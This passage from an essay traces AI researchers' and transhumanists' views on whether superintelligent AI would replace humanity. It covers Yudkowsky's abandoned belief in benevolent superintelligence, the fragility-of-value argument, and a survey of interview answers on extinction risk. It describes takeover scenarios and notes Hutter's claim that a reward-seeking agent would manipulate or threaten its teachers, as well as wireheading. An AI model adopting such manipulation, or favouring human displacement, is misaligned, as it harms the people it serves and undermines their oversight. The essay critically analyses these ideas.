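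Yudkowsky didn't want this outcome. He much preferred what he called Apotheosis, in which every human being could grow without limit. He wrote with feeling about the 150,000 people who die every day, and said that all four of his grandparents were alive and that he would like them to stay that way. He also thought that speed gave humanity its best chance of survival. Most of Goertzel's later case for hurrying is already in these essays: that somebody will build either a superweapon or a superintelligence first, that bans will leave the work to terrorists and rogue states, and that people now living will die if there is a delay.

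Yudkowsky did set one condition, which was that anyone who believed the Singularity would exterminate humanity had to believe it would exterminate them too. This excludes builders who plan to survive while everyone else dies, but it doesn't deal with consent, because sharing a risk with other people doesn't give someone their permission to impose it.

### The argument of 1997

These opinions rested on a theory of morality. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) held that "questions of morality are questions of truth". He argued that as a mind became more intelligent, it would abandon arbitrary goals because it could not justify them, and replace them with goals it had good reasons for. He gave an 85% chance that this was certain beyond some level of intelligence, at least for AIs that humans could design. He thought it was wishful thinking to expect to go on enjoying chocolate after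 becoming superintelligent.

Yudkowsky had once said that superintelligences would be ethical, but had since realised that he didn't know what "ethical" meant, and that the ultimate good "could mean rendering down all of humanity for spare atoms". He thought our fate would depend on whether they needed atoms, whether they valued humans, and whether they would upgrade us by force. If they needed atoms and didn't value humans, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions and admitted that he didn't have "the vaguest idea" of the answers.

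How could someone so unsure be in such a hurry? In September 2008, Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructed the reasoning of his 1997 self, though he warned that he didn't trust his memory of it. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Either something is really worth doing or nothing is.
2. If nothing is, all outcomes are equally good, and that possibility can be ignored when deciding what to do.
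3. If something is, humans have failed for thousands of years to work out what it is, so they need a superintelligence to find out.
4. A superintelligence that knows what is right will do it.
5. So people should build one. If it wipes out humanity, either that was the right thing to do or nothing was.

A little algebra shows the second step. Let *m* be the chance that something is worth doing, and *d* the amount by which building a superintelligence would then be better than not building it. If nothing is worth doing, the difference is zero, so the expected advantage of building is *md* + (1 − *m*) · 0, or *md*. However small *m* is, this is positive as long as *d* is positive, which step 4 was supposed to guarantee. The 1998 essay contains the same step, since it lists "life is meaningless" as a moderately probable outcome that "cancels out" of the calculation.

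The algebra is correct, but the argument leaves out a third possibility, that no goal compels every possible mind and people still love their children and don't want to die. In that case the outcomes are not equally good for us, and a superintelligence that found no reason to spare humanity would destroy what we care about and would not be right to do so. Yudkowsky came to a similar diagnosis in 2008, that he had assumed an argument able to move any mind was the same thing as what human beings mean by "right".

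De Garis thought something could outweigh the loss of humanity, whereas the young Yudkowsky argued that the loss could never be a mistake if a superintelligence caused it. Yudkowsky therefore had little need to know how likely the loss was.

### How the belief gave way

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky writes that his first doubt came in 2000, when he noticed that some people might prefer not to be killed by an AI *even if* life had no meaning. Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, would presumably be one of them, and Yudkowsky felt that someone who helps out of altruism shouldn't come to regret it. People with this preference would also have a reason to back a rival project that respected their wishes. Yudkowsky began to work out what morality a programmer could write into an AI as a backup, though he could have replied that nothing obliges anyone to respect preferences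 in a meaningless world.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described a design for a benevolent machine. Three years earlier, Yudkowsky had listed superintelligences with human-programmed goals as improbable and warned that trying to make one was "incredibly dangerous". But he still thought of Friendly AI as insurance. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he says he conceded a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, and repaired his old plans each time. He gave up the open-source project but still meant to start coding as soon as the institute had the money.

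Yudkowsky gave up the rest of his old view a year or two later, after writing a chapter for the book on AGI that Goertzel and Pennachin were editing. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he says the change was prompted by a science fiction story he never finished. Its plot needed a physical effect that forced the future into a particular outcome without any mind behind it. He compared this effect with natural selection and human intelligence, and saw that all three could be called optimisation processes, which narrow the future to a small part of what is possible.

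An AI of this kind needs a model of which actions lead to which outcomes and a ranking of the outcomes. Somebody could replace the ranking with any other without changing the model, and the AI would pursue the new outcomes just as skilfully. Nothing in the model would correct a bad ranking. Yudkowsky re-examined his 1997 design and concluded that it would "pointlessly wipe out the human species", turning everything within reach into computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. In a December 2004 reply on the SL4 mailing list, he described his old belief in "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences) as a mistake.

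The word "pointlessly" shows how Yudkowsky's view changed. In 2000 he could imagine dying for something better, but his own machine would have killed everyone without putting anything better in their place.

### Why an unshaped successor would probably be worthless

Yudkowsky gave the new argument its best-known form in "Value is Fragile", a post of January 2009. In August 2011 he took it to the builders themselves, with a paper at AGI-11, the fourth of the conferences that Goertzel had started, called "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures". The argument has four parts:

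1. High intelligence can serve almost any goal.
2. What humans find worthwhile depends on many separate values.
3. Losing even one of them could, in some cases, make the future worthless.
4. So a successor that nobody shaped with care would probably not be worth having.

Bostrom later named the first premise the orthogonality thesis. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky stated it as the claim that AIs are not automatically nice. The economist Bryan Caplan answered that no creature or group is, including humanity, and that Yudkowsky needed to claim instead that AIs had "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". Caplan found this plausible, but only because governments would make such machines on purpose. He was right that the first premise alone doesn't establish the conclusion, which was also Goertzel's point about the robot chicken. The second and third premises are meant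 to supply the rest of the argument.

Some philosophers still defend a view similar to the 1997 one. They borrow Derek Parfit's case of a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over a twinge on Wednesday. The man seems irrational, and he might change if he thought more clearly. Likewise, a mind far cleverer than ours might see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. But this shows at most that the machine would *know* what was worth pursuing. A program that always picks the action leading to the most paperclips could know this without acting on it, much as a con man can know exactly what hurts people and do it anyway. Even if moral truth did motivate every intelligent mind, builders would still have to hope that it favoured keeping humans alive, which Yudkowsky couldn't promise in 1998.

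The second premise is hard to deny. People want pleasure, friendship, knowledge, freedom, beauty, adventure and much else, and they don't seem to want all of these for the sake of any one of them. Yudkowsky aimed the AGI-11 paper partly at people who proposed some simple goal as sufficient, and partly at people who thought it wrong or unnecessary to "constrain" our creations. The second group would include many Cosmists. But a program has no wishes apart from those its design and training give it, so makers who decline to shape its goals still determine them, without considering what those goals will be.

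### A future without boredom

The third premise is the surprising one, and Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. He imagined a mind that had nearly all human values but lacked the desire to avoid repetition. It might find the best experience and replay it forever.

Suppose a successor has the resources for a billion experiences, the best possible experience scores 100, and a billion different ones would average 60.

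| Who is judging | The best experience, a billion times | A billion different experiences |
|---|---|---|
| A mind without boredom | 100 billion | 60 billion |
| A human for whom each repeat is worth half the one before | 200 | 60 billion |
| A human for whom every repeat is worth half the first | about 50 billion | 60 billion |

The mind without boredom chooses repetition, which is correct by its own standards. The human in the second row gives each individual experience the same score as that mind does, but still finds that it has wasted almost everything, because 200 is about three billionths of what the same resources could have produced. Yudkowsky has compared this to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% the right person.

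In the third row, repetition makes experiences less valuable but never worthless, so the repetitive future keeps more than four-fifths of the value and isn't fragile. The third premise is therefore a claim about how our values combine. It holds only where the absence of one thing ruins the rest, as the absence of consciousness plausibly would, and not where another good can partly make up for what is missing. Yudkowsky allowed for this, since he wrote only that *more than one* possible loss would be enough to ruin everything. He gave loss of contact with reality as another such loss, with minds forever feeling that they had made a discovery or found a perfect lover when they had not.

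Readers of his posts objected that any capable machine would need boredom. An explorer that stops at the first good mine misses better ones, so curiosity is useful for almost any goal, and it would stay useful in a changing or competitive world. This is true, but the machine would be curious only about how to reach its goal. A gold-mining machine might search for new seams for a billion years and never tire of gold. Where the options stay the same, it also makes sense to explore for a while and then keep choosing the best one found, which would lead to the repetitive future.

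Growth largely takes the place of boredom in Goertzel's Cosmism. Whether it is an adequate substitute depends on what counts as a new pattern. A summary of Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom*, reposted by MinibearRex (2013), gives the example of a person tired of a video game who doesn't want a change in the shade of the pixels to count as a new game. Goertzel asked for old patterns to improve as well as multiply, which rules out such a change if the machine's standard of improvement matches his. Yudkowsky was describing the difficulty of giving a machine that standard.

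### The Cosmist hope and the Cosmist value

None of this implies that only humans matter. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would most damage the future, and thought we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these. Nate Soares, his colleague at the institute, expanded on the point in the 2023 essay "Cosmopolitan values don't come free". Soares would count it as a win if strange artificial or alien minds filled the future and had their own sort of fun, even in ways he could hardly understand. But he expects AI to leave the future desolate, with nobody having any fun. He argues that the willingness to enjoy other creatures' happiness is one more value that a machine won't have unless something puts it there.

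Critics have noticed how much Yudkowsky and Soares share with the people they oppose. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the conclusion of the pair's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but say it comes closer than anything else to a canonical case for AI doom. A hostile Truthdig article, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding a transhumanist agenda behind the book. Soares had openly published his view of nonhuman minds two years before the book came out. It is true, though, that both men object to the machines people are likely to build and not to posthumans as such.

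Cosmists value successors that have joy, growth and choice, and hope that AGI research will produce them. Yudkowsky disputes only the hope. In the sum at the start, his argument lowers *q*, the chance that the successors are worth having, but does not change *s*, their worth. A Cosmist who accepted his premises would have to work on Friendly AI before anything else, for the sake of the posthumans.

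### Goertzel: human value is robust

Goertzel replies that human values are robust, citing how much they have already changed. A Roman who enjoyed watching men kill each other would find much of modern morality bizarre, but we don't think the future became worthless when his values disappeared.

The Roman was bored by repetition, however, and he loved some people and was conscious. His values differed from ours, but a very similar brain produced them. History therefore shows that value survives the changes human brains have gone through, but it is little evidence about a mind that never had such a brain. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) complained that when he described how small the target was, some builders asked how he could be so sure they wouldn't win the lottery. The teaching Goertzel relied on does offer better odds than a lottery ticket. His remaining argument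 is that a machine brought up among people might acquire values close to ours, and that this might be good enough. The figures for boredom show that whether it is good enough depends on which values the machine missed.

### Hanson: descendants' values always drift

Robin Hanson expects our values to change. He and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 over how suddenly AI would take off, and the institute later collected the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In one of its essays, "Two Visions of Heritage", Hanson described what we inherit as a vast stock of innovations in bodies, minds and economies. Values are part of that stock, so they should change as it grows. He has since argued more generally that our descendants will probably come to want things that appal us even if nobody builds AGI, just as foragers would have disliked much about farmers, and farmers much about us. On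 this view, much of the fear of AI is fear of the future in general.

This weakens the usual comparison between AI and a human future that stays good by our standards. My first calculation used the most generous version of that comparison, scoring a future under human leadership at 1. Suppose drift would lower that score to 0.3. With even odds of displacement and a 1% chance of successors worth 0.9, the expected loss from displacement falls from about 0.50 to about 0.15. Anyone who treats human descendants as safe heirs and machines as usurpers has to explain why this drift doesn't matter.

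Part of the explanation is that values have so far drifted among creatures who kept sympathy, boredom and consciousness, whereas an AGI could lack any of these from the start. Another part is speed, since people who dislike where their society is going have usually had generations to argue about it. Parents whose children reject their values also don't normally expect the children to kill them. Hanson relies on law and property to prevent that, but neither would make the successors' own lives worth living if the fragility argument holds for them.

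### Carlsmith: who should control the future?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts more of Yudkowsky's case, but worries about where it leads. In *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, a series of essays from 2024, he restates the fragility of value so that it applies to any two agents. If their values differ slightly even after full reflection, a future optimised very intensely for one will probably be worth little to the other. Small differences matter because the optimisation is extreme. Two neighbours who weigh pleasure and friendship a little differently can live side by side for decades, but if one could rebuild the galaxy to suit his own values as fully as possible, the other might find almost nothing in it that she wanted.

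This restatement applies to humans as well as machines. Unless I also assume that people are sufficiently alike deep down, it gives me a reason to fear other humans with great power, including the makers of a perfectly obedient AI, and to want that power for myself. Carlsmith sees this urge in a passage by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wanted to install a "Gardener" over the entire universe to keep competition from eroding human values. Carlsmith doubts that anyone should be so eager to be the gardener, who decides what counts as a weed.

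Carlsmith wants people to be gentle towards unfamiliar minds without assuming that we can trust the ones we make. One of his examples is Timothy Treadwell, who lived among wild bears in Alaska and treated them very gently until one killed and ate him. Carlsmith looks to the habits that already let humans with different values live together, such as tolerance, respect for boundaries and the sharing of power.

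His doubts do not affect the first two premises, but they do change the conclusion, because a single missing value ruins everything only if one mind, or many minds with the same flaw, gets to optimise everything. If many different minds divided the future between them, some parts could be dull or horrible and others splendid. But the division would last only if the strongest party chose to keep to it. That would require machines that care about keeping bargains with the weak, which is itself a particular value that builders would have to know how to give them.

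## Other AGI researchers and transhumanists, 2008–2014

De Garis and Goertzel wrote books about succession. Most other people working on AGI in these years wrote about it only in passing, and some said nothing about it until asked.

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a member of LessWrong, began emailing AI researchers a short list of questions about risk. His *Interview series on risks from AI* includes professors of mainstream AI as well as people who were trying to build AGI. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, summarized the interviews in *Kruel AI Interviews*. It counted 37 experts, most of whom apparently found it implausible that human-level AI would cause human extinction.

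Kruel asked when human-level AI would arrive, how fast it might improve itself, how probable human extinction was, and about precautions, such as how important it was to make AI safe before building it. He did not ask whether extinction would be bad. In the version he sent to Shane Legg, he assumed it would be, defining "negative" consequences as human extinction and "extremely negative" ones as human suffering. Anyone who welcomed succession had to say so unprompted, so a researcher's silence on the question in these interviews is weak evidence of what he thought. By the time Kruel published Jürgen Schmidhuber's answers, most of the people he had written to had not replied, and a few had asked him not to publish what they wrote.

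### Schmidhuber: the survivors decide

Schmidhuber directs IDSIA, an AI institute in Switzerland. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Kruel asked how likely badly done AI was to wipe us out, and he joked, "Low for the next few months." But he thought it highly likely that, in the next few decades, an AI would make itself vastly superhuman within hours or days, mostly because some of his own work seemed "almost there". One example was his Gödel machine of 2003, a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the new version will better achieve the goal its user has chosen.

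Such a machine is dangerous because its user can give it any goal. Schmidhuber expected that once somebody published practical code for one, many users would give their AIs many different goals, which would often conflict with those of humans. The AIs would compete, and the laws of physics and the supply of resources would determine which goals helped an AI to multiply. All attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs would exist therefore seemed "doomed" to him. This is more alarming than anything in Goertzel's reply to the Singularity Institute, yet Schmidhuber drew no practical conclusion from it. A LessWrong reader was shocked that he didn't add that nobody should publish the code.

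Schmidhuber then asked which values are "good" and answered that "the survivors will define this in hindsight". He may have meant only that the survivors will call their own values good, or that whatever survives really is good, in which case no takeover could be bad. His reason, that only survivors promote their values, supports just the first reading. If a cult killed everybody else on Earth, it would have done something terrible even though nobody was left to condemn it.

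His later remarks are clearer. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which criticises people who welcome an AI takeover, quotes him as saying that humans "will not remain the crown of creation". He added that this was okay because he saw grandeur in being a small part of a universe that is becoming more complex. On organism.earth, he predicts that AIs will spread through the galaxy to places humans can't follow, and compares the change to the emergence of life 3.5 billion years ago.

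But he did not expect the machines to kill us. In a 2017 interview with the consulting firm BCG, he said that superintelligent AIs would mostly be interested in one another. He pointed out that people don't kill ants just because people are smarter, and that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the humans. But people with no hostility toward ants still destroy their nests when they want the ground, and the total weight of the world's ants does not protect those nests. The comparison also fits badly with what he had told Kruel, because AIs that compete for resources will want some of the things humans need. His calm seems to come partly from his values and partly from an optimistic forecast, and it is hard to say how calm he would be without the forecast.

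Laurent Orseau, another AGI researcher who answered Kruel, suggested that what people count as moral may depend on how much power they have. He imagined that a filthy, abusive stranger starts following you in a remote forest and won't leave. You have a box in your pocket with a button that would make him vanish painlessly, and nobody would ever know. Orseau guessed that most people would be highly tempted to press the button, though they would more firmly refuse to use a gun. Even so, he thought the risk of extinction would be fairly low if builders took the risk seriously.

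### Hutter and the worth of a mind

Marcus Hutter did some of his early work on one of Schmidhuber's research grants. He devised AIXI, a mathematical description of the most intelligent agent possible, which no real computer could run. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he used the theory to think about a society of software minds and the ordinary humans watching from outside it, whom he called "outsiders".

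Hutter argued that the outsiders' fate depends on how the society grows. In an inward explosion, the software minds turn a fixed amount of matter into ever more efficient computers. The outsiders soon stop understanding what they see, and the process looks to them like a black hole viewed from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, the minds convert more and more matter into computers and compete with the outsiders for resources. The outsiders can probably only flee, and soon they can't flee fast enough. The expansion then ends "or converts" their existence. Hutter called this "a threat to outsiders". He observed that computing was already growing in both ways, with faster computers and more of them.

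He also thought that an agent like AIXI, which pursues only reward, would likely manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more of it. He thought preventing AGI research would be politically "very difficult (but not impossible)", and suspected that a singularity might already be unavoidable. On likelihood, then, he was closer to the Singularity Institute than to Goertzel, though he gave no probability of extinction.

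Hutter's most unusual argument is that society would value each life less if minds were software, because they would be cheap to copy. People value life, he argues, because a person is expensive to produce and replace. He compares this to information, which lost value as it went from handwritten documents to printed books and then to electronic files. He expected governments to stop paying his salary once a digital version of him could do the same research for almost nothing. He also thought it might become "ethically acceptable" to freeze, modify or kill AIs at will if they were abundant or had backups.

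This confuses price with worth. A glut of copies would reduce what anyone would pay for another researcher, but no copy would suffer less or want to live less because there were others. Backups do make a difference, because somebody who dies doing something dangerous and wakes up as yesterday's copy has perhaps lost only a day. A mind without a backup loses everything when it dies, no matter how many other minds exist.

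The argument is also awkward for Cosmists. Some of de Garis's Cosmists valued one artilect at a trillion trillion humans, while Hutter expected an individual mind in the posthuman society to count for much less than a person does today. If he was right, an advocate of succession would have to explain why a civilisation that treats its members as disposable would be good.

Hutter did not advocate posthuman succession. He wrote that he had considered only which futures were plausible, not which were desirable, because desirability was subjective and it was unclear how much choice people had. He wondered whether "we" meant all humans or whichever species was dominant, and whether the survival of at least one conscious species that appreciates the universe might be a universal value. By that standard alone, replacing humanity with such a species would be no loss, but he only raised the question.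 He believed that any sufficiently high intelligence is conscious and that a person survives uploading. He would therefore not have shared Bostrom's worry about a civilisation with nobody in it to enjoy it, and he need not have regarded the "converted" outsiders as dead.

### A welcome from outside the field

Donald Loveland, a specialist in automated theorem proving who had been retired for ten years and had never heard of Hutter, welcomed succession more plainly than anyone else Kruel interviewed. He put the chance that humans would eventually go extinct at 95%, because he thought artificial minds would naturally replace humans or humans would evolve into them. He considered people safe from an AI takeover for the rest of this century. When Kruel asked about other dangers, he said he hoped humanity would survive them long enough to "evolve into, or be taken over by, another type of intelligence".

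Two other academics predicted that humans would lose status, without saying whether they minded. Michael Dyer, who worked on getting computers to understand language, gave a 100% probability that humans would lose their dominance, and thought they would avoid extinction only if "our robot masters" decided to keep some of them. He reasoned that any civilisation that doesn't destroy itself will build synthetic minds for space travel, because biological bodies are too well adapted to their own planet. Peter Gacs, a theorist of computation, put the probability of human extinction near 1%. He thought that humans might become irrelevant to the progress of knowledge, but that nobody would then find it important to eradicate them.

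Gacs treats humans losing the leading role and humans dying out as separate forecasts. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely may still expect succession, so Kruel's extinction figures don't measure how many respondents expected humans to stay in charge.

### Wang, Hall, Loosemore and Waser: the danger is exaggerated

Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University who later debated safety with Muehlhauser, doubted that human-level AI could make itself vastly superhuman within a few years. He expected AI to work on roughly the same principles as human thought. He thought better hardware and more knowledge would make it more capable, but not "completely uncontrollable or incomprehensible". But even if AI works on the same principles, people might have no hope of controlling a million ordinary minds running a hundred times faster than ours.

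Wang compared the demand for provably friendly AI to asking the Wright brothers to prove that airplanes were safe before building one, or asking parents to prove that a baby would be ethical. He thought an AI's behaviour would depend heavily on its experience, so its makers would have to educate it to be friendly. He was right that a proof at the design stage can't cover everything the machine will later learn. But an early airplane could kill only a few people, and its designers could learn from the crash. Parents already know that almost all babies grow up with recognisably human feelings.

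Wang wrote that AI could cause extinction, "like all major scientific and technical results", but refused to give a probability, which he thought would have no mathematical meaning. He considered the danger a reason to choose carefully rather than to stop, and he said nothing in favour of replacing humans.

J. Storrs Hall, who wrote *Beyond AI*, wanted machines to have a conscience but called it a "pipe dream" to define friendliness to the human race, let alone prove it. Unlike Wang, he expected rapid self-improvement to become easy. He pointed out that in 1970 all the world's computers might just have been able to run one human-equivalent program, which could hardly have improved itself. By 2050, he expected, computing would be so cheap that self-improvement would probably be trivial. He thought extinction "unlikely but not inconceivable", and imagined it happening because one army built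 an AI into a doomsday device and another called its bluff.

Hall thought the best defence was for the rest of the world to become as smart as possible as fast as possible. This is a version of Goertzel's case for hurrying and has the same problem, because the AIs meant to protect everyone have to be safe themselves. Hall also recommended standard quality assurance and testing, but de Garis's objection about machines that modify themselves could be raised against this.

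Richard Loosemore, a lecturer at Wells College who wanted to model AGI closely on human psychology, agreed with the institute about almost everything except how hard it would be to make AI friendly. He gave a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2025, and thought it nearly certain that a well-designed one could improve itself very quickly. He called it "absolutely essential" to make AI provably friendly first, but "not a difficult task at all". In his view, the institute thought the task impossible because it considered only the kinds of AI that could not be made provably friendly.

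Loosemore dismissed Kruel's question about extinction as loaded. He argued that AIs with unstable motives would never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. This argument deals only with instability, and a machine could consistently pursue the wrong goal. Developers have since built very capable general systems without being able to prove what motivates them, which also counts against his optimism. He expected at least some people to join the successors by choosing to raise their own intelligence to the level of the AIs.

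At AGI-11, where Yudkowsky presented his paper on complex values, Mark Waser proposed "Rational Universal Benevolence" as a simpler and safer alternative to Friendly AI. He based it on game theory and evolutionary ethics, which hold that agents who deal with one another repeatedly can do better by cooperating. He also objected that Friendly AI divided the universe into "us" and "them", a complaint Goertzel made about Bostrom four years later. Waser hoped that humans and machines would coexist under a shared morality, not that machines would replace humans. But, like the LessWrong commenter who felt no empathy for bacteria, he relied on humans having something to offer the machines.

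### Legg and Hibbard: the danger is real

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", gave a talk on superintelligent machines to about 50 people in London on Halloween 2009. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes its climax as a slide headed "A vision of the early 2020's: the Halloween Scenario". Legg co-founded DeepMind the next year. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* points out that he answered Kruel's questions a year after that. By then he was running a company that intended to build the technology he was warning about.

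Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. When Kruel asked how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction, Legg distinguished between extinction within a year of human-level AI and extinction within a million years, which he thought was probable anyway. He put the first at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He thought a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of humans would do so "pretty efficiently", without prolonged suffering. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second.

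Legg did not argue that good successors would make up for any of this. He wanted much more funding for work on the risk, and he worried that if companies and governments noticed it too late, they would panic in secret and start an arms race. He kept building because he saw "a chicken and egg issue" in which researchers couldn't make AGI safe until they understood how it would work. A LessWrong reader replied that researchers can study a design and check that it is safe without switching it on. Legg's reason for continuing is similar to Goertzel's, but Goertzel had no strong sense of the probability of disaster, while Legg thought it might be as high as 50%.

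Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, had been warning about AI for longer. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, his annotated list of his writings, includes a 2005 review in which he criticised Kurzweil for failing to deal adequately with the dangers. In August 2010, two months before Goertzel's post on the Scary Idea, Hibbard sent *The New York Times* an article called "AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices".

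In 2003, Hibbard published a critique of the institute's guidelines on Friendly AI, and in 2005 he criticized Yudkowsky's plan for having an AI work out humanity's collective wishes. Yudkowsky concentrated on the design of the machine, while Hibbard wanted governments to regulate AI without banning it, and the public to have "collective, democratic control" over it. Hibbard also worked on design. In a 2012 paper, he addressed "wireheading", in which an AI interferes with its own reward or deceives itself instead of achieving anything. His solution was to have the AI score its actions by their effects on the world, according to its model of the world. Self-deception then scores badly because it leaves the world unchanged. The institute gave another of his papers its prize for the best AGI safety paper at AGI-12, and made him a research associate that December.

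Yet Hibbard had large ambitions for posthumans. In his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he rejects a future of "introspective humans staying cozy on planet Earth" and wants people to become far more intelligent, gain mastery over nature and find out why there is a universe at all. AI, he writes, could help us "create or become" beings better suited to long space voyages. Creating such beings, rather than becoming them, might mean handing over to somebody else, and he doesn't choose between the two. But he says he wants humans in the far future to learn why the universe exists, which suggests that he expected humans to still exist then.

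Hibbard accepted the warning, worked on the problem, and still wanted posthumans. Goertzel's lower estimate of the danger therefore didn't follow from his ambitions for posthumans.

At least one of Kruel's respondents wanted powerful AI but no artificial persons. Eray Ozkural, who was trying to complete an AI based on a design by Ray Solomonoff, wrote that he couldn't imagine any reason to create an artificial person superior to himself in every respect. He wanted AIs that solved scientific problems on demand and had no aims of their own. "I prefer that as humans we remain at the helm", he wrote in the discussion that followed.

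### Omohundro asks what would be lost

The interviews in Goertzel's *Between Ape and Artilect* left more room to discuss value than Kruel's did, because Goertzel could follow up on an answer. The book includes Steve Omohundro, whose paper on AI drives had become a standard argument that AI is dangerous. In *The Global Brain, Existential Risks, and the Future of AGI*, Goertzel (2011) asked him about existential risk and found that he disliked the phrase.

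Omohundro objected that it assumes we know what "existence" we are risking. It is clear what extinction means for an animal species, but once people can rewrite their genes and rebuild their bodies, it will be much less clear when they have lost "something precious". He thought the biggest risk was failing to identify the qualities that matter most to humanity and to make sure that technology strengthens them. His list included love, humour, music, curiosity, friendship and children. He worried that trying to measure such things could destroy them, as he thought standardised tests had damaged children's love of learning.

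Goertzel's reply is surprising, given that he wrote the Manifesto. He suggested that "family" or "poetry" might have meaning only within the whole of human life, in which case an AGI that met an abstract definition of either would not really have it. He admitted, "I'm honestly not sure what I think about this train of thought." If the idea is right, it may also apply to joy and growth, and a universe full of minds that met his definitions of them could still lack what people care about when they use the words.

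The two men agreed that AGIs should absorb human values by living among people, as children do. Omohundro pointed out that machines would probably become too fast for human society to keep up with. He thought builders had "tremendous leverage" in choosing the goals of the first systems, and compared the choice to writing a country's constitution. He accepted the danger and wanted to preserve certain human qualities without insisting on the human form.

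### Prisco, Cannon and Chu

Among transhumanists, Giulio Prisco was the Manifesto's most enthusiastic advocate. In 2008 he had resigned from the board of Humanity+, then called the World Transhumanist Association, because he thought it had become too moderate. He saw its publication of Goertzel's book as a return to "real, radical and visionary transhumanism". Although Goertzel denied that Cosmism was a religion, Prisco proposed it as a "meta-religion", a loose framework in which science and existing religions could meet.

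Prisco described humanity as a species "preparing to leave biology behind and spread to the universe". This means he wanted humans themselves to be transformed, though the Ten Convictions he had drafted allowed for some people to stay human. His review does not mention that AI might kill anyone. That may only be because he was writing to recommend a book he loved, and it is not evidence that he had considered the danger and dismissed it.

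Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, compared each of the Ten Convictions with his own beliefs in January 2010, and revised the comparison in 2026. He agreed with much of the list, including the conviction that technology would eventually resurrect the dead. He disagreed mainly about the body and about danger. Mormons believe that having a body is a step towards becoming like God, and that the dead need one again before heaven is complete. Cannon therefore saw no reason for a mind to give up its power over the physical world to become independent of its old body.

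Cannon discussed danger through the biblical story of Jonah, who foretold the destruction of Nineveh. The inhabitants changed their behaviour and the city survived, so a prophecy can be a warning that people make false by heeding it. He thought humanity risked fulfilling "horrible prophecies" as well as wonderful ones, and that complacency would never be justified. This is a better attitude to forecasts than that of de Garis, who predicted a war so confidently that he left little for his readers to do. But Cannon wrote about catastrophes in general and gave no estimate for AI. He called humans "Gods in embryo", expected them to grow into something far greater, and wanted everyone to be transfigured rather than replaced.

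Ted Chu, a former chief economist of General Motors, came closest to wanting humans replaced. In *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* he urged people to create "Cosmic Beings", minds that would vastly surpass us and not need organic bodies. In an admiring review, Zimmerman (2014) explains that Chu regards humankind both as an end in itself and as a means to something higher, and so as "a transitional species". Chu borrowed from Nietzsche, who scorned a future "last man" content with comfort, and argued that economic prosperity is mainly a means to this larger purpose.

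Chu also argued from safety. A large meteor could kill everyone, and if self-conscious life is rare, its loss would be a tragedy for the cosmos. This is a good reason to settle other planets or build a defence against meteors. It supports creating Cosmic Beings only if humans can't do these things themselves, and even then the beings could help humanity without succeeding it.

Chu was more careful than de Garis about destiny. He warned that people might never create Cosmic Beings, and that transhumanists might be wrong to think such beings would contribute to cosmic evolution. He also said nobody should call them inevitable, because twentieth-century totalitarian movements had used talk of destiny to justify terrible acts. He accepted that most people would not adopt transhumanism, and in effect appealed to scientific, industrial and financial elites, which makes the problem of consent worse.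 Zimmerman expected some readers to want the informed consent of the billions of people affected, and others to want a halt until somebody had dealt with the possible harms. Chu answered the second group that such caution would have prevented many of the best inventions of the past 150 years, but this does not meet the first group's demand.

Of the people in the table, only Loveland, Chu and, less certainly, Schmidhuber accepted that other minds might take humanity's place. An empty cell means the person did not address the question in the interview or text.

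| Person | Likelihood of displacement or extinction | Value of the outcome | Certainty of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber | Displacement expected; extermination not | Calm about losing the leading role | Fairly high, but mostly from later remarks |
| Hutter | Serious threat to outsiders if growth is outward | Expressly left open | High |
| Loveland | 95% eventually, but not this century | Hoped for evolution or takeover | High, though from one brief answer |
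| Dyer | Loss of dominance certain | | High on likelihood |
| Gacs | Extinction about 1%; irrelevance possible | | High on likelihood |
| Wang | Possible; refused to give a probability | Treated extinction as a danger | High on likelihood, moderate on value |
| Hall | Extinction unlikely | | High on likelihood |
| Loosemore | Dangerous designs would fail first | Expected some humans to keep pace | Moderate |
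| Waser | Cooperation makes the danger manageable | Wanted humans and machines to share a morality | Moderate |
| Legg | Perhaps 5%, perhaps 50%, soon after AGI | Treated extinction as a danger | High |
| Hibbard | Serious threat | Wanted humanity transformed | High |
| Ozkural | High if AIs have selfish goals of their own | Wanted humans to stay in charge | High |
| Omohundro | Serious, but early choices can reduce it | Wanted human qualities preserved | High |
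| Prisco | | Wanted humans transformed | High on value |
| Cannon | Catastrophe possible; no estimate for AI | Wanted humans transfigured, with bodies | High on value |
| Chu | Success in creating successors not guaranteed | Wanted humans to create higher successors | Moderate, from Zimmerman's account |

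## What the polls of AGI researchers show

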